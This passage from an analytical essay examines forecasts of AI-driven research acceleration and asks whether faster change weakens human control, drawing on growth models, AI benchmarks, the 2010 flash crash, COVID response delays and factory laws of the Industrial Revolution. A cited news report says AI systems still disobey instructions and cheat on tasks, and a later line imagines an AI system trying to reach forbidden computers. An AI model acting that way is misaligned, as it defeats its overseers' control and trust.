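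The larger problem is that history contains only two such jumps. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that continuous acceleration, without separate growth modes, could have produced the same record. We also can't tell from the curve whether AI would cause a third jump, or when one would happen. In 1998 Hanson thought one might come within about 50 years, after which the economy would double every one month to four years. The record is good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, but we can't infer much from it about what AI will do.

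In Hanson's fit, the transition to industry was smoother than the transition to farming because industry still needed farms, whereas farming largely replaced foraging. By the same logic, AI that replaced human work would probably bring a more abrupt change than AI that still needed people to work with it.

Growth theory gives a reason to expect rapid change. Machines help produce output, and people invest some of the output in more machines. Normally this loop slows down because each new machine needs workers. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* explains that standard models usually predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such predictions depend on a very small difference in one parameter. If output rises with capital raised to the power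 α, growth eventually slows when α is slightly below 1 but accelerates without limit when α is slightly above 1. This is a good objection to infinite growth, but it is less reassuring about the next few decades, because growth could still be very fast for a long time before it slows.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* requires much less than a new growth mode. It depends on research effort, the total amount of thinking that people and AI systems put into research. They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of technological progress. Doubling every year would be more than enough, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

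Ten times as much research would fall far short because of two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way, and each discovery leaves harder ones for later. A simpler calculation than the one in their paper shows roughly where the 600 comes from. If human research effort keeps growing by 4% a year, it will be about 50 times larger in a century, and that growth keeps progress steady as ideas become harder to find. Working on the same hard problems ten times faster would take at least ten times as much effort again, or about 500 times today's, and duplicated work would raise that number further.

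They then estimate how fast AI research effort could grow in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

| Source of growth | Cautious case, per year | Over ten years | Fast case, per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | None | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| More efficient algorithms | 2.5 times | 10,000 times | 5 times | 10 million times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 1,000 times | 2.5 times | 10,000 times |
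| AI research effort | 5 times | 10 million times | 25 times | 100 trillion times |

A later passage in the paper gives a ten billion-fold increase for the cautious case, but the stated growth rates produce a ten million-fold increase. That is still over 10,000 times the 600-fold requirement, so the growth rates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the cautious case would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

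The conclusion is more sensitive to three other assumptions. The first is that AI reaches parity, meaning that AI systems can together do almost all of the thinking that research requires. The ten years begin only once that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades, but someone who expects people to remain necessary for even a few percent of the work can reject the calculation for that reason alone.

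They also assume that growth continues for a decade after parity. In the cautious case, limits on electricity have already stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own development. The fast case adds a software feedback loop, in which AI systems find better algorithms and so produce better AI systems without extra hardware. This loop keeps accelerating only if each of many successive doublings of research effort at least doubles software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this roughly even odds.

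The least supported assumption is that more thinking would keep producing more technology at the historical rate. Economists estimated that rate from periods when the number of researchers grew by a few percent a year. Nobody has seen what happens when research effort grows by a factor of ten million while the number of laboratories stays about the same.

Critics object that research depends not only on thinking but also on slow experiments, such as drug trials, and on laboratories, equipment and pilot plants that people have to build and run. If this infrastructure grows slowly, each extra unit of AI thinking adds less than the one before.

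MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, and they raise their requirement tenfold, to 10,000 times, to allow for it. They also give reasons to think the slowdown would be limited:

- Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow progress in medicine.
- AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of work designing each experiment and analysing its results, or use old data and simulations instead.
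- Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, first by moving human workers into them and later by using robots.
- AI researchers could train for the equivalent of a million years, and each could be an expert in many fields at once.

Averaging progress across fields works less well when the fields depend on each other. A theory of a new material has no practical effect until someone can make the material. If a decade brought a century's worth of progress in mathematics but only ten years' worth in medicine, it would not feel like a century of progress to a patient.

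The tenfold allowance is also a guess. Suppose the physical side of research stays fixed, and effective research effort rises with the amount of thinking raised to the power *a*. Ten million times as much thinking then meets the 600-fold requirement if *a* is at least 0.4. If *a* is 0.3, effort rises only about 126-fold. If some experiments have no substitute, *a* falls towards zero as thinking becomes abundant, and no amount of thinking is enough. The forecast is plausible if AI reaches parity, but the margin is much smaller than a comparison between 600 and ten million suggests.

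### What AI systems can do in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it 50% of the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in roughly three years, or about once every five months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months in earlier estimates.

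A system that fails half the time cannot replace an employee. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, has suggested that systems could handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026, but current tests could not reliably confirm this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a similar problem with other tests, which were meant to be hard for years but which AI systems mastered within months. Still, Anthropic's Economic Index shows the same broad pattern in ordinary use, with Claude succeeding less often as tasks get longer.

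Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, so AI systems take longer to reach the top of it than they do on a single test. Epoch's data to September 2026 show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A point doesn't correspond to any obvious amount of useful work. Using Epoch's data, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the index rises about 6.5 points when the computing power used for training grows 2.7-fold. On that basis, a gain of 14 points a year is like multiplying training computing power by eight or nine every year. This is very fast, but the rate has been fairly steady, and an intelligence explosion would require it to rise.

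Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research is done by AI. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress.

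These two findings are consistent, because the bottleneck formula shows that even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

The 26% figure has its own weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share of work AI does doesn't show how important that work is. AI could do a quarter of the tasks but contribute very little to what makes research succeed. It could also speed up the other 74% by helping the people who do it, in which case the 1.35 estimate would be too low.

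### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep getting faster even if developers added no more staff or computing power. In their models, even fully automated research might not lead to the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted, because the research could run into diminishing returns.

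Their model is a loop. A more capable AI system makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next system more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the links multiply to more than 1:

(algorithmic progress per unit of research growth) × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

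The first term is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is the 6.5 from Epoch's data. To meet the condition, the middle term must therefore be above 1/6.5, which means each point on Epoch's index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on this estimate Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

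The real gain seems to have been smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because the engineers were judging their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

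But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain from the newest models could be larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers found the latest systems much more useful. Two of the economists behind the calculation, writing for METR (2026), call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

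Several limits could stop such a loop or make it brief:

- Researchers need computing power to test ideas. Epoch AI estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while final training runs took only 10%.
- Some improvements have low ceilings. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as efficient.
- Some better algorithms help only with larger training runs, so AI systems that discovered them would still have to wait for more chips.
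- Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

AI progress could also accelerate while hardly anyone outside the field notices. AI systems learn most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate soon than the broad abilities that most jobs need. Progress in one could still help the other, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn from much less data.

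*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Growth can't be infinite in reality, and the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which nobody has achieved. But it does show that growth might accelerate sharply even if the rest of the economy is not highly automated.

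### Outside the laboratories

The change is much slower among ordinary firms. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited in August 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, half of all firms would use AI in about five years. The figure doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so it misses firms that go from using it occasionally to relying on it daily.

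Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may not notice small gains, and they are not experts on what AI will soon be able to do. But if AI were already transforming most firms, nine out of ten executives would be unlikely to miss it.

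AI should affect software faster than other industries, because programmers adopted it early and can release a product without manufacturing anything. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This is what one would expect if the slow steps were deciding what to build, checking it and persuading people to use it.

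Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about automated AI research rest partly on two case studies in which Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and a newer model might do better. But they suggest that writing the code for an experiment is easier for AI than judging whether the experiment answers the question.

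All of this counts more strongly against the idea that capability turns into useful results almost at once than against the forecast of a century of progress in a decade. It doesn't refute that forecast, because the forecast assumes AI that can do nearly all of the thinking in research.

### Forecasts

Experts' forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different events.

| Source | Forecast |
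|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | 53% thought it at least 50% likely that automated research would make technological progress over ten times faster within five years |
| Experts, August 2025 | 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029 |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), August 2025 | 8% chance of the same |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its own successor without help |
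| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades before AI transforms the economy |

The first row comes from an AI Impacts survey described in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, and the next three come from Cunningham and colleagues. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, can see research that outsiders can't, but his company also benefits when investors expect rapid progress. His forecast is compatible with the superforecasters' 8%, because AI might be able to build its successor but no faster than people do.

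The most prominent recent warning is a September 2026 paper by Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. Frontier AI research now employs a few thousand people. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reached expert level, one company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of millions more. They cite models in which AI progress becomes ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation, so that a year's progress at the present rate would take around five weeks.

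Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) says that the explosion hasn't begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. Some projections it cites have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. It also acknowledges several limits on the pace: AI systems still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more.

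The length of training runs is hard to reconcile with a year's progress every five weeks. Developers would have to shorten the runs greatly or make most of their progress by improving models they had already trained. Both are possible, since much recent progress has come from further training and better tools after the main run. But a tenfold acceleration would need both more researchers and a change in how companies develop AI.

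### Evidence that would separate fast from slow

Rapid progress alone can't settle the matter, because it could come simply from spending more on chips and staff. An expert workshop that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 ran into the same difficulty. Some observers see the use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The two views do predict different things in the next few years:

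| What to measure | If the fast view is right | If the slow view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per point on Epoch's index | Rises above about 15% | Stays below it, or rises briefly and falls back |
| Algorithmic progress when staff and computing power stop growing | Speeds up | Slows down |
| Pace of AI progress once AI does well over half of the research | At least doubles | Changes little, because experiments and human review take as long as before |
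| AI's ability to choose good research questions | Soon follows its ability to code | Lags for many years |
| New products and firms' productivity | Rise soon after capabilities do | Rise slowly, as firms reorganise |

The results could also be mixed. If the first three measurements supported the fast view and the last supported the slow one, AI companies would have systems far more capable than those most of the economy was using.

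Companies could measure the first row by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams while the others kept the old one. The second row is harder to measure because no company wants to stop buying chips for an experiment, but a chip shortage might provide a natural test.

The last row will probably be the easiest for outsiders to see and the last to change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the feedback is stronger, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. This can begin before any acceleration is visible, and anyone relying on productivity statistics could learn of it years late. The earlier signs are inside the companies, and Cunningham and colleagues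 found no public data on one of the most important, how much each company spends on running AI for its own research.

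## Does speed itself reduce control?

If AI research began to accelerate inside a few companies, outsiders might learn of it late. The harm from that delay would depend on how quickly problems grew and whether people could also respond faster than usual.

### How a delay multiplies a problem

Suppose a problem doubles in size every D months, and T months pass between its first appearance and an effective response. In that time it grows by a factor of

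2^(T/D)

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The seven-month and four-month doubling times are estimates, from different periods, for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. They measure capability rather than harm, and a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't cause twice as many frauds or accidents. It may help prevent some. The table illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast for AI.

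With a 24-month lag, cutting the doubling time from seven months to four makes the problem about six times larger by the time anyone deals with it. Shortening the lag matters just as much. If people respond to a problem that doubles every four months in 12 months instead of 24, it grows 8-fold instead of 64-fold. Growth depends only on the ratio of the lag (T) to the doubling time (D), so a society that responded twice as quickly to a problem growing twice as quickly would be no worse off. In asymmetric acceleration, D falls but T doesn't.

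Real problems eventually stop doubling. For example, an epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a fraud runs out of victims. The formula also doesn't account for whether the harm can be undone. People can delete spam even when there is 64 times as much of it, but they can't recall a virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A quick response doesn't help if nobody knows what to do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they do, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but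 nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause.

Between these two stages there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still do so cheaply. Suppose a technology's harmful effects become clear after five years and the technology becomes entrenched after 15. Speeding it up could change this period in several ways:

| What happens five times faster | Effects become clear | Technology becomes entrenched | Time left to act |
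|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 years |
| Both learning and entrenchment | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years |
| Only entrenchment | Year 5 | Year 3 | None |
| Only learning | Year 1 | Year 15 | 14 years |

These numbers are invented, but they show that speed doesn't always shorten the time to act. If both processes accelerate, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law will be too late. The worst case is a harm that takes a fixed time to appear. If AI tutors affected how children develop, researchers might need five years to find out, and by then most schools could depend on the tutors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something closer to the last row, where capabilities improve quickly and AI spreads slowly. In that case people would have longer to act than if everything had stayed slow.

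According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge recommended keeping technology controllable by leaving several technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. For instance, many small power stations are easier to change than a few huge ones, although the huge ones may produce cheaper electricity. He treated long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct. A company can replace an AI model within months, but the data centres that run it have most of these features.

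Collingridge also thought competition made correction harder, because rivals try to do the same thing better and stop exploring alternatives. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not explaining who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could gain influence over it. This omission matters because discovering a harm in time does little to help people who have no say in the response.

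### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call law's tendency to fall behind technology the pacing problem. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma because even a legislature that could pass laws instantly might not know which ones to pass.

An obvious answer is to regulate early. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a 2014 call to regulate AI "early and often", and is sceptical of this approach. Amodei thinks detailed safety laws would have been premature even in 2023, nine years after that call, which gives the sceptics some support.

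History also gives some reason for optimism. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that regulation often lags behind technology but later catches up. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Tighter controls cut estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power stations in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. But thousands of people died every year while the rules caught up, and the article acknowledges that this pattern counts as success only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage.

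Some technologies are much easier to control than others. A new kind of factory may emit a pollutant that regulators already understand. Nuclear power and aviation are riskier and more complex, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, and engineers can add several layers of protection. According to the article, problems are more likely when the harm works in an unfamiliar way or depends heavily on how people react, or when the technology consists of broad, loosely defined capabilities.

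AI has all three of these difficulties. The small number of frontier developers makes oversight easier, as with nuclear power, but this helps less with open-weight models.

### What a week cost in the COVID-19 pandemic

Epidemics are a good place to measure the harm done by delay, because infections grow by doubling. In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated what would have happened if Americans had reduced their contacts sooner. They used data on people's movements to model how the virus spread within and between more than 3,000 counties. They adjusted the model until it matched reported cases and deaths up to 3 May 2020, which gave them an estimate of how quickly transmission had fallen in each county. They then ran it again with the same fall starting one or two weeks earlier.

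In the version released in May 2020, acting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55% of those reported. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83%. Each week of delay therefore more than doubled the number of deaths.

These results assume that people would have behaved the same way a week or two earlier. Many stayed at home because they had seen reports of overcrowded hospitals, and they might have ignored the same advice before those reports appeared. The model also can't separate the effect of government orders from that of voluntary caution. The count stops on 3 May, so some of the deaths counted as prevented might only have been delayed.

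Models of other countries give similar results. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, a study of Germany by Dehning and colleagues, estimated that each infected person passed on the virus at a rate of 0.41 a day and recovered at a rate of 0.12 a day. Infections therefore grew at the difference, 0.29 a day, and doubled about every 2.4 days, so a five-day delay would multiply them roughly fourfold. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, describes a study of China by Yang and colleagues, which estimated about 41,000 cases by the end of April if controls had started five days earlier and about 352,000 if they had started five days later.

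*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* used regional data and found that the date of the order had only a modest effect, of about one day, on how long a region took to reach its peak in cases and deaths. Regions that acted late did take considerably longer, which suggests that there may be a threshold after which an order works much less well. This evidence is useful because it comes from what regions did rather than from a simulation, but the study measured when the peak came, so it doesn't contradict the estimates of how many people died.

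Speed also affects whether it makes sense to wait for better information. Officials can sometimes do better by holding a costly measure in reserve while they learn more about a disease. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that this doesn't work when an epidemic grows as quickly as early COVID-19 did, because officials have to decide before they can learn much. They have to slow the spread first to gain time to learn. This is a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma, as long as people can relax the first measures later.

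### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official investigation, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), reconstructs the events almost to the second. (The CFTC and SEC are the US regulators of futures and securities markets.)

Prices were already falling that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its computer program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them again. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few new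 buyers had arrived. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

The contracts lost about 3% of their value in the four minutes after 2:41. At 2:45:13, high-frequency traders began rapidly passing contracts among themselves. They traded over 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

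The exchange had set the conditions for this halt in advance. According to *The Flash Crash*, a study by economists, the system stopped trading when so few people were willing to trade that orders would have moved the price by more than six index points. During the halt, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through, which gave buyers time to return without the price falling further.

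The exchange's staff had no time to meet in those 14 seconds. But they had already taken the time to decide what counted as an excessive movement, how long to stop trading and whether a computer could act without permission. The computer only had to detect the movement, which it could do almost instantly.

One recovery after a halt doesn't prove that the halt caused it, since buyers might have returned anyway. But in *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) recommended more such pauses. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

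In the market for individual shares, automatic pauses did harm. Many trading firms' own systems stopped trading after sharp price movements so that staff could check what was happening. When many firms withdrew at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. A few firms went back to trading by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. In 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier levels, with some shares selling for a penny and others for $100,000.

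The exchanges agreed to cancel these trades after the market closed. They could do this because a share sale is an entry in a record. Regulators then took much longer to change the rules:

| Response | Time after the crash |
|---|---|
| Preliminary official report | 12 days |
| Approval of trading pauses for individual S&P 500 shares | 35 days |
| Final official report | Almost 5 months |
| Approval of a new system of price limits | Almost 25 months |

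The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the price limits, which stop trades in a share outside a set range after a sudden movement. The limits caused problems of their own on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy set off another sharp fall. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products that day, and says an SEC study found that trading rules had made the volatility worse.

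China had an even worse experience in January 2016 with a new rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. The index reached both limits twice in the first four trading days. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts thought the limits were too low and too close together. Researchers disagree about whether traders who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second. The regulator admitted that the rule had done more harm than good and suspended it.

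A rule set in advance works best when people know roughly what kind of failure to expect, a computer can detect it, and pausing does little damage. For example, an AI company could automatically cut off a system that tried to connect to forbidden computers. An automatic halt for workers' gradual loss of bargaining power would be much harder to design, because no single event would trigger it.

### When people respond faster

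Governments can respond in much less than 24 months. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, a broad surveillance and security law, within 45 days.

Vaccine developers also worked much faster than usual. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

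Fast change can also produce evidence sooner. In the final Pfizer-BioNTech trial, researchers gave the vaccine to about half of some 44,000 volunteers and a placebo to the rest, then waited for enough people to catch COVID-19. Because the virus was spreading quickly, it took them less than four months to record the 170 cases used in the main analysis.

Suppose people notice a problem only once it has grown fourfold, and then need ten months to stop it. If it doubles every seven months, they notice it after 14 months and stop it after 24, when it has grown about 11-fold. If it doubles every four months, they notice it after eight months and stop it after 18, when it has grown about 23-fold. Faster growth is still worse, but much less so than if the whole lag had stayed at 24 months, when the problem would have grown 64-fold.

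The rapid responses were possible partly because everyone could see the emergency. Daily death counts and pictures of full hospitals made it hard for politicians to postpone a decision. A problem inside an AI company might produce no such pictures, and a gradual shift of power might look like ordinary economic news.

Much of the work was also finished before the emergency began. British officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Scientists had worked for decades on mRNA, the technology behind the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and research on related viruses had shown them which protein to target. Counting only the months after January 2020 makes the vaccine's development look much faster than it was. Some comparable groundwork exists for AI, including methods for testing models, but nobody has a reliable technique that companies could adopt in a crisis to align very capable systems.

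Governments, companies and patients also largely agreed on the goal, which was a safe vaccine. Governments paid for manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the companies that succeeded made a lot of money. With AI, an effective response might require the leading companies to give up money or a lead over their rivals, so they would have a reason to resist it.

Even a response several times faster than any before it can be slow compared with the problem. About 300,000 people in the United States had died of COVID-19 by the time vaccinations began there in mid-December 2020.

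Hurried laws can also be hard to reverse. Congress gave some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers an expiry date but then renewed many of them for years. Britain's Coronavirus Act set a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and most of them expired. An expiry date helps only if legislators are willing to let the powers end.

### Which delays can shrink?

Faster change is clearly harder to control if the response to it stays the same. The remaining disagreement is about how much the response would change, which probably differs for each part of the lag.

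Suppose it takes 24 months to respond to a problem: six to notice it, 12 to decide what to do and six to carry out the decision. If the problem doubles every seven months, it grows 11-fold in that time. If it doubled every four months, the response would have to take no more than about 14 months to keep the growth to 11-fold. An emergency procedure that cut the decision from 12 months to one would be enough, since the total would then be 13 months. But if the problem doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in the 12 months needed to notice it and carry out the decision, however quickly legislators made it.

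Faster lawmaking is enough for a moderate acceleration, but in an extreme one people would also need to find problems earlier and have remedies ready to use. Some remedies may take a minimum amount of time however urgent the problem is, such as the time needed to build equipment, train staff or see whether a treatment has delayed side effects.

Researchers could estimate these limits by recording when each of many past problems appeared, when officials recognised it, when they made a decision and when the harm began to fall. They would need to include slow failures as well as famous successes, because well-handled emergencies alone would make every lag look easy to shorten. They would also need to record how fast each problem was growing, to see whether people respond faster to faster-growing problems or only to more visible ones.

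Governments could use timed exercises to estimate roughly how much delay preparation can remove. One group of officials could face a simulated AI incident of a kind they hadn't prepared for and record how long they took to understand it, agree on a response and reach the people who had to carry it out. Another group could then face the same incident with emergency powers and technical advisers already in place, and governments could compare the two times.

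## What earlier transformations show about steering

A timed exercise can show how quickly officials respond when they share a goal. Past transformations are better evidence of what happens when people want different things. A nuclear weapon destroyed a city less than seven years after the laboratory discovery that made it possible. Britain's Industrial Revolution and climate change both unfolded over generations, but they set powerful groups against each other. The damage to the ozone layer also built up over decades, but an agreement to address it faced far fewer obstacles. If speed were the main obstacle to steering, people should have handled all three slow cases well.

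### Wages and health in the Industrial Revolution

In 1845 Friedrich Engels complained that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was largely right (*Engels' pause*, 2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages (what people could buy with their pay) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

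Allen explains both periods with one model. New technology increased the demand for machines and buildings, so the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of their profits until there was enough capital to match the technology, and wages then began to rise with output. If he is right, workers' later gains owed little to anyone's decision to help them.

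Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws (tariffs that kept bread expensive until 1846). Allen suspects these were incidental. If he is wrong about the Corn Laws, Parliament could have raised living standards sooner by repealing them, but landowners profited from expensive grain.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes the pause itself. He recalculates Allen's 46% as 39%. With newer data, he finds that output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by about 12%. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. Labour's share of national income hardly changed, and profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. Two other recent estimates put real wage growth between 1780 and 1840 at 35% and 46.5%, although Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

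Crafts thinks the real problem was slow growth. Output per worker rose by a little under 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, a rate that would take about 175 years to double it. The population was also growing so fast that, on earlier patterns, wages should have fallen by about a quarter. Crafts therefore sees a period with few gains to share, whereas Allen sees a conflict over who got them. In both accounts, workers waited decades for much improvement, during a change that was extremely slow by the standards of AI forecasts.

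In Allen's account, wages caught up because factories still needed workers. If AI replaces human labour, as 80,000 Hours thinks it could, a pause in wage growth might not end by itself.

Life expectancy at birth in England stayed at around 40 from the 1820s to the 1860s, even as the country grew richer. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. His figures exaggerate the difference, because a fast-growing town has many young children and therefore many child deaths, but the large industrial towns were still much deadlier than the countryside. Parliament passed a Public Health Act in 1848, but it left many towns free to do nothing, and local taxpayers often opposed paying for sewers. Parliament did not impose general public health duties on local authorities until the 1870s.

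### Sixty years of factory laws

Officials noticed the harm to factory children early. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, in 1784, before the industry's main expansion, Lancashire magistrates asked a Dr Percival and other doctors to investigate the mills. Many of the children were parish apprentices, poor children whom local authorities sent to work there. Apparently because of the doctors' report, the magistrates decided to stop sending apprentices to mills where children worked at night or for more than ten hours a day.

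Parliament took much longer:

| Year of Act | Main limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices: 12 hours a day, no night work | Visits by local magistrates and clergymen |
| 1819 | Cotton mills: nobody under 9, 12 hours for those under 16 | Very weak |
| 1831 | 12 hours for those under 18 | None |
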